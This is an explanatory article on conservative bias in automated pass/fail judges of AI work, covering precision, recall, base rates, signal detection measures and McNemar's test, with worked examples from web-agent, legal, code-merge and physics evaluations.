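# Conservative Bias in Automated Judges: Precision, Recall and Pass/Fail Evaluation

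## Automated judges and the four counts behind their verdicts

An automated judge is a program or language model that marks another system's work as pass or fail. AI developers and outside testers use these judges to run evaluations. They give a system a batch of tasks, the judge marks each attempt, and the system's score is the share of attempts that pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human directly judges whether each item is correct.

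A conservative judge is more likely to fail good work than to pass bad work. It has high precision (most of the work it passes is good) and low recall (it fails much of the good work).

An automated checker can fail a correct answer because of how it is worded. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks for web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If an agent answers in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, it fails despite being right, because the checker for that task accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares judges of web agents with human experts, describes this case.

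The verdict here depends on which matching rule the task's designers picked. Zhou and colleagues wrote three for questions with a text answer. "Exact match" passes only a reply identical to the stored answer. "Must include" passes any reply that contains the stored answer, so the sentence about Portland would pass, and so would a reply saying that the park is *not* Acadia National Park. For answers that people phrase in many ways, "fuzzy match" uses GPT-4, a language model, to decide whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. A later audit, *WebArena Verified*, reviewed all 812 tasks, repaired checkers that did not fit their tasks, and replaced the simple search for a string of text with comparisons that allow for differences in type and format.

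### Rules, tests and language models

Exact match is about the simplest form of a rule-based checker, a program that compares the work with a stored expectation. The expectation need not be text. When a WebArena task is to change something on a website, a program inspects the site's database or pages afterwards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, shows why this matters with the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

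A test suite runs the work instead of comparing it with an answer, so it suits software well. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python project and then runs the project's tests on the agent's solution. The solution passes only if the tests that had been failing now pass and no existing test breaks. Anthropic classes both test suites and rule-based checkers as "code-based" graders, but they are worth distinguishing because an exact-match rule accepts only one answer, while a test suite passes any program that behaves as the tests require.

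Large language models (LLMs) can judge work that no simple rule or test captures, such as a long answer to a legal question. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. The instructions can be very short. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean law, GPT-4o receives a question, the official answer and the answer under test. It returns only a 1 if the answer is correct and complete enough compared with the official one, or a 0 if not. Other judges give a rating, and someone has to choose the lowest passing score. NNetNav, one of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, rates an agent's attempt from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher counts as a pass.

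Automated judges took over much of this marking because human graders are slow and expensive at such volumes, while a program can mark many answers and apply the same procedure to every system.

### The reference label

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its verdict on each item with a reference label, the correct verdict, which usually comes from human annotators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Items with both a reference label and a judge's verdict form a calibration set. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use the term "golden set" for the labelled items on which they test a judge.

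Lù and colleagues had six experts label the web-agent attempts by reviewing the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and settle disagreements by discussion. A second annotator then labelled one agent's WebArena attempts, and the two sets of labels agreed on success 89.3% of the time. That is high, but the annotators still disagreed on roughly one attempt in nine, so a judge that matched one annotator perfectly would be marked wrong on those attempts if scored against the other.

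Calculations of a judge's accuracy mostly treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and assume that annotators either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disputes. Every rate defined here rests on the same assumption, so when a reference label is wrong, a correct verdict from the judge counts as an error.

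### The four counts

Comparing the judge's verdict with the reference label gives four possible outcomes. A true pass is good work that the judge passes, and a true fail is bad work that it fails. A false fail is good work that the judge fails, like the answer about Acadia, and a false pass is bad work that it passes.

A false pass is bad work that the judge passes. Lù and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent finds the right cereal and puts it in the cart, but stops without buying it. The judge, GPT-4o, describes the cereal as purchased and marks the attempt a success.

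Statisticians call these outcomes true and false "positives" and "negatives". Here "positive" means "pass", so a true pass is a true positive (TP), a false pass is a false positive (FP), a true fail is a true negative (TN), and a false fail is a false negative (FN).

Suppose a judge marks 200 answers, of which 120 are good and 80 are bad according to the reference labels. The judge passes 72 of the good answers and 4 of the bad ones. These invented numbers are enough to work out every basic rate.

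| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 72 (TP) | 48 (FN) | 120 |
| Bad answers | 4 (FP) | 76 (TN) | 80 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

| Rate | Formula | Value | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (θ) | (TP + FN) / all | 120/200 = 60% | the true share of good answers |
| Recall (t) | TP / (TP + FN) | 72/120 = 60% | the share of good answers that the judge passes |
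| False-pass rate (f) | FP / (FP + TN) | 4/80 = 5% | the share of bad answers that the judge passes |
| Specificity (1 − f) | TN / (FP + TN) | 76/80 = 95% | the share of bad answers that the judge fails |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 72/76 = 94.7% | the share of the judge's passes that went to good answers |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 148/200 = 74% | the share of all verdicts that match the reference label |

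Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, terms common in medical testing. Recall and the base rate are both 60% in this example by coincidence. The base rate depends only on the answers, so it would be the same under any judge.

Emmert‐Streib, Moutari and Dehmer (2019), in *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making*, call the four counts the fundamental measures because the other rates are calculated from them. They also point out that several familiar rates use only half of the table. Recall uses the row of good answers, specificity uses the row of bad answers, and precision uses the column of passes. The 48 false fails are outside the column of passes, so they do not affect precision. Adding another thousand false fails would leave precision at 94.7% but lower recall from 60% to about 6%.

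### When the mix of answers changes

Precision and the false-pass rate both involve the 4 bad answers that passed, and people often mix them up. The false-pass rate is those 4 divided by the 80 bad answers, or 5%, while one minus precision is the same 4 divided by the 76 passes, or 5.3%. The two figures are close here only because the numbers of bad answers and passes happen to be close.

Give the same judge a harder batch, in which 20 answers are good and 180 are bad, and suppose that it still passes 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. It now passes 12 good answers and 9 bad ones. The false-pass rate has not moved, but precision has fallen to 12/21, or 57.1%, and 43% of the passes go to bad work. The general formula shows where the change comes from:

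precision = tθ / (tθ + f(1 − θ))

The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are good and pass. The bottom adds the share that are bad and pass. With t = 0.6, f = 0.05 and θ = 0.6, the result is 0.36/0.38, the 94.7% of the original table. With θ = 0.1 it is 0.06/0.105. A precision figure therefore belongs to a judge and a particular mix of work together, and someone who quotes it without the base rate has left out part of the result. Recall and the false-pass rate do not have this problem, since each looks only at good answers or only at bad ones. (They can still shift if the new answers are harder to judge, which is a different matter from there being fewer good ones.)

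The word "positive" can also mislead readers because, as Collot and colleagues note, evaluators differ over which class it names. In a safety test, one team may call a "safe" response the positive and another a "violating" one. Swapping the names exchanges recall and specificity, but precision becomes the share of *fails* that went to bad work. In the table of 200 answers, that share is 76/124, or 61.3%. So if "positive" means "fail", the same verdicts give a precision of 61.3% and a recall of 95%. A reader who took "positive" to mean "pass" would think the judge passes nearly all good work and a lot of bad work, which is nearly the opposite of what it does.

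### What accuracy hides

Accuracy uses all four counts and does not depend on which class is positive, but it combines the two kinds of error. The judge in the table makes 48 false fails and 4 false passes, and its accuracy reflects only the total of 52 mistakes.

A second invented judge marks the same 200 answers and makes the same number of mistakes, but with the two kinds of mistake swapped. It fails 4 good answers and passes 48 bad ones.

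| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| False fails | 48 | 4 |
| False passes | 4 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 70.7% |
| Recall | 60% | 96.7% |
| Specificity | 95% | 40% |

The first judge rejects two in five good answers, and the second accepts three in five bad ones. They have the same accuracy, but their errors are too different for the judges to be used interchangeably.

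Accuracy also changes with the base rate. On the harder batch, with 20 good answers and 180 bad ones, the first judge gets 12 good answers and 171 bad ones right, so its accuracy rises from 74% to 91.5%. The judge has not improved, but the batch has fewer good answers for it to fail. Collot and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where one class is rare, a judge can reach high accuracy by giving every item the common class's verdict. On the harder batch, a program that failed every answer without reading it would score 90%.

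The same thing happens with real automated judges. *Beyond Case Law* reports a human check of GPT-4o as a judge of its own answers to practitioners' questions about fire-safety rules. Two of the researchers rated the answers independently, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with a maximum of 1). GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the humans on 88.3% of answers.

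That 88.3% is the sum of true passes, at 61.2% of all answers, and true fails, at 27.1%. The rest were false fails, at 10.8%, and false passes, at 0.9%, so the judge failed twelve good answers for every bad one it passed. Precision was 98.6% and recall was 85%. Precision is also higher than recall in the invented table, but the gap there is much wider. Swapping the two error figures would leave the 88.3% unchanged.

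## What makes a judge conservative

A judge that fails 48 of 120 good answers may be poor at telling good answers from bad ones, or it may tell them apart well but pass only those with very strong evidence in their favour. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists use it to study how people decide on uncertain evidence, such as whether they heard a faint sound. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for tasks in which an observer must tell two types of stimulus apart, as a judge must do with good and bad answers.

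### Evidence and the criterion

The theory assumes that a single number can express the judge's evidence that an answer is good. Good answers tend to have higher numbers than bad ones, but the groups overlap, since an oddly phrased correct answer may look weaker than a fluent wrong one. The judge passes every answer whose evidence is above a fixed level, called the criterion, and fails the rest. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and passes those rated 4 or higher, the rating is a rough version of the evidence and the pass mark is the criterion. Most judges return only a verdict, so an evaluator has to work out the criterion from recall (t) and the false-pass rate (f).

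The usual formulas assume that the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that both curves have the same spread. The function z(p) gives the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve is below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

Centre the bad answers on 0, the good answers on d', and call the criterion k. The share of bad answers above k is f, which puts k at −z(f). The share of good answers above k is t, which puts their centre z(t) above k. The distance between the two centres is therefore

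d' = z(t) − z(f)

This is discrimination (d' is read "d prime"). The midpoint between the groups is d'/2, and c is the distance of the criterion above that midpoint:

c = k − d'/2 = −½[z(t) + z(f)]

A judge is conservative if c is above zero and lenient if c is below zero. In the table of 200 answers, t is 60% and f is 5%, so z(t) is 0.25 and z(f) is −1.64, which gives a d' of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. In the human check on Korean fire-safety questions, GPT-4o had a recall of 85% and a false-pass rate of about 3%, which gives a d' of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.4. GPT-4o discriminated better than the invented judge but was still conservative.

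The sign of c does not depend on the bell curves. It is positive whenever t and f add up to less than 100%, meaning that the judge fails a larger share of the good answers than it passes of the bad ones. Because this compares shares, c can be positive even when false passes outnumber false fails. On the harder batch of 20 good and 180 bad answers, the invented judge makes 8 false fails and 9 false passes, but its c is still 0.7 because t and f have not changed.

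### What recall costs when only the criterion moves

If the judge's d' stays at 1.9 and only its criterion c changes, the formulas give t and f for any value of c. The results for the 200 answers are as follows, with precision calculated from unrounded figures.

| c | Recall (t) | False-pass rate (f) | Good answers passed, of 120 | Bad answers passed, of 80 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
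| −0.7 | 95% | 40% | 114 | 32 | 78% |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 99 | 14 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| 1.4 | 33% | 1% | 39 | 1 | 98% |

Raising c from 0 to 0.7 makes the judge reject 10 more bad answers but also 27 more good ones, nearly three good answers for each bad one. With c at 1.4, the judge rejects only 3 more bad answers and another 33 good ones, about 11 for each. Precision is already near its ceiling at 0.7, so losing more recall can improve it only slightly. Moving the judge back to a neutral criterion would raise its accuracy from 74% to 83%, though it would be no better at telling good answers from bad. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

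People can shift their decision criterion when instructed to. In a target-detection experiment reported in *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants' average criterion (c) was −0.13 when the researchers stressed finding targets and 0.73, which is more conservative, when they stressed avoiding false alarms. Participants' sensitivity (d') was similar in both conditions.

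If a judge passes none of 80 bad answers, f is 0% and z(f) is infinite, even though the judge might well pass a bad answer in the next batch. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of passes and 1 to the total, so f becomes 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

A more serious limitation is that c depends on the items. If the 80 bad answers are replaced with worse ones, so that the judge passes 1% of them instead of 5%, c rises from 0.7 to 1.0. It rises because the midpoint between good and bad answers has shifted, even though the judge's bar has not moved. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when language models choose to act, point out that c therefore has no common zero across benchmarks. We can tell which of two judges is more conservative only if both have marked the same items.

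### Faults that look like a high criterion

**Poor discrimination.** Suppose a judge passes 72 of the 120 good answers, as before, but also passes 32 of the 80 bad ones. Its recall is still 60%, but d' is only about 0.5, and c is zero, so the judge is not conservative. Lowering its criterion would help little. If it passed 83% of good answers, it would also pass 67% of bad ones, compared with 17% for the judge in the table at the same recall.

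A judge can be both conservative and poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B passed 39.3% of correct answers and 33.3% of incorrect ones. Those rates give a criterion c of about 0.35, which is conservative, and a sensitivity d' of only 0.16. Its verdicts depended so little on correctness that moving the criterion would mostly change how many answers passed, with little effect on the share of them that were correct.

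A judge can be conservative because it applies a stricter standard than the annotators. Suppose a user asks how long they have to appeal against a fine, and the answer correctly says thirty days but omits that the period starts when the notice arrives. Annotators who mark only for correctness label the answer good, but a judge instructed to require completeness fails it. This counts as a false fail and raises c, even though uncertainty about the answer did not cause it.

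The verdicts alone cannot show whether a judge is biased toward failing answers or has a stricter standard for a good answer. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, a study of human vision, explains that signal detection theory locates the criterion only relative to the evidence, so a change in either one can produce the same data. An evaluator can test for a stricter standard by relabeling the answers according to it. Suppose that 44 of the 48 false fails were correct but incomplete, and that every good answer the judge passed was complete. Under the stricter labels, the 44 become true fails. Recall rises to 72/76, or 95%, and c falls to about 0.1, which means that most of the apparent bias was a disagreement about what counts as good.

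*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case, in which five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some models rejected a correct recommendation because no customer review positively confirmed one of the requirements, treating "not proven" as "wrong". These models demanded more proof, which resembles a stricter standard, but their standard for a good recommendation was unchanged. One way to tell the two apart is to add evidence while keeping the work fixed. A review praising the service could make the restaurant acceptable, but the answer about the fine would fail whatever evidence was added, because it would still lack the starting date.

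A judge can have a blind spot, meaning a type of correct answer that it always fails. The exact-match checker failed the full sentence about Acadia National Park because it fails every full sentence, however strong the evidence that the answer is correct. If the 48 false fails in the table were all full sentences and the 72 true passes were all bare names, recall would be 0% on full sentences and 100% on bare names. The overall c would still be 0.7, which wouldn't describe how the judge treats either type.

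Sorting a judge's errors by item can show whether a few items account for many of them. Zhu (2026) did this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* for a judge that was lenient overall rather than conservative. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of points they should contain. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. But 25 of its 85 errors fell on just five of the 130 checklist lines, and a team that saw this would probably start by rewriting those five.

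Chen and colleagues' results show that a judge's stated confidence helps distinguish a blind spot from a high criterion only in some models. In theory, a judge should report high confidence in its wrong rejections if they come from a blind spot and lower confidence if they come from a high criterion. Gemma-3-27b gave an average confidence of 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For qwen3-next-80b the figures were 94.4 and 94.9, but it did not have a fixed blind spot. Its rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96% when the researchers attached a detailed account of how the recommendation had supposedly been checked, while the restaurants and reviews stayed the same.

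**Abstention.** Some judges can return "cannot tell" as well as pass or fail. Suppose a judge gives the 120 good answers 72 passes, 8 fails and 40 abstentions, and gives the 80 bad answers 4 passes, 60 fails and 16 abstentions. If the evaluator's software counts every abstention as a fail, the result is the original table, with a c of 0.7. If it leaves the abstentions out, recall is 90%, f is about 6% and c is about 0.1. Much of the bias then comes from how the software handles abstentions. Leaving them out also skews the result, because it removes the answers that the judge found hardest.

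Asking a model to be careful in order to raise its criterion can make it abstain instead. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave two small models a "conservative" prompt before they answered factual questions. The models refused to answer 10.6% and 8.0% of the time. The criterion moved by at most 0.11, and discrimination fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

### When "positive" means "fail"

The analysis so far treats a pass as the positive verdict. With "fail" as positive, the same 200 verdicts have a precision of 61% and a recall of 95% (see the previous section). The signal detection measure d' stays at 1.9, while c changes from 0.7 to −0.7. In a paper using that convention, this judge would count as liberal because it readily gives the positive verdict.

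Two recent studies of language-model judges use opposite sign conventions for c, so their values can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as positive. When they attached more detailed accounts of the checking, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and c went from −0.94 to about −1.6. With "pass" as positive, those values would be +0.94 and about +1.6, so the judges started out conservative and became more so. Cai and colleagues count an acceptance as positive, so a more negative c means a more lenient judge.

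Everyday usage can also reverse the meaning of "conservative". Most people would call a content filter conservative if it blocks anything doubtful, but in signal detection theory that filter is liberal if "block" is the positive verdict. Naming the verdict that the system withholds when in doubt is safer.

Reversing a question can also show whether a judge that often answers "No" is conservative or just biased towards the word. Dong and colleagues tested models for this with questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. The usual wording asked whether using the tool was a wise choice, and a reversed wording asked whether it was a mistake. A model that is conservative about acting should answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second, while a model biased towards "No" will tend to give that answer to both. Under the usual wording, 18 of the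 21 models with a well-measured criterion were conservative about acting. Of the 16 models that were also given the reversed wordings, four were mostly just biased towards "No", and the other twelve were still conservative after that bias was removed. These models were deciding whether to act, not grading, but an evaluator could run the same check on a judge by asking whether an answer is correct and then whether it is wrong.

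### What moves the criterion in language models

Cai and colleagues gave their 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no official answer to compare it with. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main set, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. On average, the judges passed 76.7% of the correct answers and 57.6% of the incorrect ones. This gives a c of about −0.5, which means the judges as a group were lenient from the start.

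The researchers then added an explanation supporting the proposed answer and changed nothing else. Average c fell by 0.39 with either a plain justification or deliberately persuasive text, and by 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning. Average d' rose by less than 0.1 in each case, too little to distinguish from no change. The judges became more willing to pass both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, while the share of incorrect answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points.

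An explanation borrowed from a different question had the opposite effect. All 14 judges moved towards rejection, by 0.95 on average, and passed only 46% of correct answers and 25.5% of incorrect ones. Those averages give a c of about 0.4, so changing the text beside the answer turned the same models from lenient to conservative on the same answers. Calling a model a conservative judge without saying what it was shown is therefore risky.

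Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, could be used to adjust the criterion. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer, so the study measures how well a model's confidence tracks its own correctness and does not test how it judges another system's work.

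Temperature changed both c and discrimination. For the base version of Llama 3, on one of the two question sets, c rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest. Discrimination, which Cacioli measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 75% to 86%. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the model had not become more knowledgeable. Cacioli's explanation is that a person in a detection experiment faces the same stimulus whatever their criterion, whereas a higher temperature changes the model's answer, which is the thing being assessed.

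The study has two complications that matter for judges. First, the evidence for correct and incorrect answers had unequal spread in all 42 conditions. The simple formulas for d' and c assume equal spread, so values computed from one pair of rates are best read as approximations. Second, the program that marked the answers was itself an automated judge. A human spot-check put its false-match rate at 1.3% and its missed-match rate at 30.1%, mostly because its lists of acceptable answers were incomplete or the models' answers were wordy. Cacioli argues that the missed matches affect every temperature alike, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

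The criterion can shift without a change in discrimination, though. Dong and colleagues trained each of four models to imitate a copy of itself that they had pushed towards acting. All four became more likely to act, with no significant change in discrimination.

Models also withhold answers outside grading. In *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied relation extraction, in which a model reads a text and picks the relation between two named things, such as a person and a company, from a list. They counted a response as conservative when the model's reasoning included a suitable relation that was not on the list, but its final choice was "no relation" or another poor fit. They counted it as a hallucination when the model invented an unsupported relation. Their main finding is that conservative bias occurs twice as often as hallucination.

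That ratio is weaker than it sounds, because the two rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of all items, while the conservative rate is a share only of the items on which the model fell back on "no relation" or a similar option. When both are calculated as shares of all items, using the paper's definitions and figures, withholding is more common than invention in only three of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and temperature where the model had to choose from the list. GPT-4 withheld more often than it invented on financial filings, but invented more often on news and web text. The study also used only items whose reference label was "no relation" or "other relation". By those labels, "no relation" was often the correct choice, and the information was lost because the list had no option for it.

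## Diagnosing the bias from confusion counts

Precision well above recall establishes something weaker than that a judge is conservative, though readers are likely to conclude that it is when a paper reports only those two figures.

Both rates are fractions with the true passes on top. Precision divides them by TP + FP, the number of passes the judge gives, and recall divides them by TP + FN, the number of items that deserve one. As long as there is at least one true pass, the rate with the smaller bottom is the larger one. Precision therefore exceeds recall exactly when FP is smaller than FN, which means that false fails outnumber false passes and that the judge gives fewer passes than the items deserve. The pass ratio shows by how much:

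pass ratio = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = recall / precision

In the table of 200 answers, the judge passes 76 when 120 should pass, a pass ratio of 0.63. Dividing recall (60%) by precision (94.7%) gives the same ratio, so a reader can calculate it without the counts.

Weather forecasters call this ratio the frequency bias. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, illustrates it with an invented year in which forecasters predict rain on 120 days and rain falls on 105. The ratio is 1.14, so the forecasters predict rain slightly too often. CAWCR points out that the ratio compares only totals and does not measure how well the forecasts match the weather. A judge that passed 120 of the 200 answers at random would have a perfect pass ratio of 1.

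### The base-rate trap

The pass ratio depends on the mix of work as well as on the judge. If a share θ of the items is good, false fails make up (1 − t)θ of all items and false passes make up f(1 − θ). The first is larger than the second when

θ > f / (f + 1 − t)

For any judge, precision exceeds recall above this base rate and is lower than recall below it. Lee and colleagues derive the same formula for the base rate at which a judge's raw score changes from too high to too low.

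A very lenient judge can still show the symptom of precision above recall. A judge with a recall of 96% and a false-pass rate of 75%, similar to rates researchers have measured in a real judge, has a crossover of 0.75/0.79, or about 95%. If 9,700 of 10,000 items are good, it passes 9,312 of the good items, fails the other 388, and passes 225 of the 300 bad ones. Its precision is 9,312/9,537, or 97.6%, which is above its recall, even though its criterion c is about −1.2, which is very lenient. It makes more false fails than false passes only because there are so few bad items to pass.

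A conservative judge can also have higher recall than precision. The judge from the table of 200 answers, with a recall of 60% and a false-pass rate of 5%, has its crossover at 0.05/0.45, or 11%. If fewer than 11% of the items are good, its recall is above its precision.

| Share of good items | Precision of the lenient judge (recall 96%) | Precision of the conservative judge (recall 60%) |
|---|---|---|
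| 10% | 12.5% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 56.1% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| 97% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

The crossover is below 50% exactly when f is smaller than 1 − t, which is also the condition for c to be positive. So on a set with equal numbers of good and bad items, precision exceeds recall if and only if the judge is conservative. With an unbalanced set, an evaluator can get the same answer by comparing the share of good items that fail (1 − t) with the share of bad items that pass (f).

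High base rates of good work are becoming more common as AI systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the best agent, GPT-6-Astra, got 49 right. On a set where 98% of the work is good, a program that passed 95% of items at random, without reading them, would have a precision of 98% and a recall of 95%, and so would show the symptom of a conservative judge.

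### Working through a real judge

A full set of counts allows a better diagnosis. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) reports one for a judge of computer code. A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same part of a file in different ways and someone must decide what the combined file should contain. An earlier collection, ConflictBench, holds 180 such conflicts from open-source projects, the outputs of five traditional merge tools, and human labels for whether each output was desirable. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the conflict, a tool's resolution and the developer's own resolution, and scored how acceptable the tool's version was as a match in meaning. The pass mark was 0.5.

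Five tools and 180 conflicts make 900 possible cases. Shen dropped cases that had no usable label, cases where the tool left the conflict unresolved, and some that the judge could not compare, leaving 292.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable resolutions | 117 (TP) | 64 (FN) | 181 |
| Undesirable resolutions | 0 (FP) | 111 (TN) | 111 |

Precision is 100% and recall is 64.6%. The pass ratio is 117/181, or 0.65, so the judge passed about two-thirds as many items as the human labelers did.

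The next step is to ask whether chance could explain the imbalance between 64 false fails and no false passes. McNemar's test does this. It ignores the items on which judge and human agree and treats each disagreement as a coin toss that could have gone either way. The usual version divides the difference between the two error counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (FN − FP) / √(FN + FP)

Here z is 64/√64, or 8. If false fails and false passes were equally likely, all 64 disagreements would be of the same type about once in 10^19 samples.

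With few errors, the version of the test matters more. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions, including an exact one that adds up coin-toss probabilities. The exact version is too cautious, so it misses real differences. In 88% of their 9,595 scenarios, it raised a false alarm less than 3% of the time, when the target was 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never went above 5% in their scenarios. One of their medical examples has seven disagreements in one direction and one in the other. An evaluator who found seven false fails and one false pass would get the same p-values, 0.070 from the exact test and 0.039 from mid-p. If all the errors go one way, it takes at least five for the mid-p value to fall below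 0.05.

The coin-toss argument assumes independent items, but Shen's are not fully independent because each conflict can supply up to five of them. The result holds even if the false fails came in groups of five, because the 64 would still cover at least 13 different conflicts, all with errors in the same direction, and mid-p for 13 against 0 is about 0.0001.

McNemar's test still depends on the base rate, because it tests whether the pass ratio is 1, not whether c is zero. On 10,000 items, the lenient judge makes 388 false fails and 225 false passes. This gives a z of 6.6, which is overwhelming evidence of an imbalance but not of conservatism. On a batch of 20 good and 180 bad answers, the conservative judge makes 8 false fails and 9 false passes, so the test does not detect its bias.

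So the procedure must also compute the two rates, each with an interval. Recall is 117/181, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 71%. The observed false-pass rate is 0/111, but the data are compatible with any true rate up to about 2.7%, since at that rate a sample of 111 bad resolutions would still contain no false passes about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of bad items gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

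How much a false-accept rate of 2.7% matters depends on the share of resolutions that are desirable. In Shen's mix, where 62% are desirable, precision would still be about 97.5%. If only 10% were desirable, the same judge's precision could be as low as 73%. The finding of zero false accepts, and the 100% precision that follows from it, therefore apply only to this sample.

With no false passes, d' and c need the log-linear correction, which turns 0/111 into 0.5/112, or 0.4%. This gives a d' of about 3.0 and a c of about 1.1, but both values depend heavily on the correction. Lee and colleagues use a different one in their confidence intervals, adding one pass and one fail to each group, which gives noticeably lower values. Using the upper limits for f lowers them further.

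| False-pass rate used | Where it comes from | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | add 0.5 to the passes and 1 to the total | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.9% | add one pass and one fail | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 2.7% | upper limit, 111 independent resolutions | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 12% | upper limit, only 23 independent conflicts | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The last row is included because the 111 undesirable resolutions would come from as few as 23 conflicts if each shared its conflict with four others. Every row has a positive c, so it is safe to call the judge conservative on these items, given these labels. How conservative it is and how well it discriminates are much less certain.

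The results above cover the outputs of traditional merge tools. Shen then used the judge on resolutions written by language models. Five of those failed a simple mechanical check because the code did not parse or declared the same thing twice, but the judge passed four of them. The judge was asked to compare meaning and was not told to check syntax, but most developers would call unparseable code a bad resolution. A false-pass rate measured on one kind of work may therefore underestimate the rate on another.

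### Splitting the counts

A single confusion table can combine groups of cases on which a judge behaves very differently. CAWCR warns forecasters that pooled results lean towards the most common conditions and can hide large differences between seasons or regions. Splitting the sample into groups of similar cases addresses this, provided each group is large enough to support its own estimate.

An obvious way to split the counts is by question difficulty. Suppose the 200 answers come from easy and hard questions. On the easy ones the judge passes 64 of 80 good answers and 3 of 20 bad ones, and on the hard ones it passes 8 of 40 good answers and 1 of 60 bad ones. The totals are still 72 and 4, and the overall c is 0.7. But c is about 0.1 on easy questions, where the judge is close to neutral, and 1.5 on hard ones, where it fails most of the good answers.

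Splitting by type of answer or type of checker can be just as informative. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck answers that automated graders had marked wrong on widely used benchmarks. On two benchmarks with rule-based graders, 88 of the 130 rechecked answers were correct. On two others, where a language model does some or all of the grading, 7 of 120 were correct. The pooled rate across all four benchmarks is 38%, which is far from the rate for either kind of grader.

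One rule-based failure involved a question about the tension in a rope around three balls. The reference solution was √6·P/18, where P is the weight of each ball, and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the grader compared the form of the expressions, so it did not recognize them as equivalent and gave no credit. The physicists examined only answers marked wrong, so their audit could find false fails but not false passes. It therefore cannot supply a false-pass rate or a value of c for any of the graders.

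Splitting the table matters most when "positive" means different things in different parts of it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from the real conversations of 50 chat groups that shared an AI assistant. A typical request asks the assistant to post a reminder about booking tickets for a group trip, and the reply has to use the departure date the group settled on. GPT-5.6-sol judges each reply against a list of criteria. A grounding criterion is met if the reply reflects a particular fact from the chat, a service criterion if it does something the request calls for, and a penalty criterion if it makes a particular mistake, such as using an outdated departure date.

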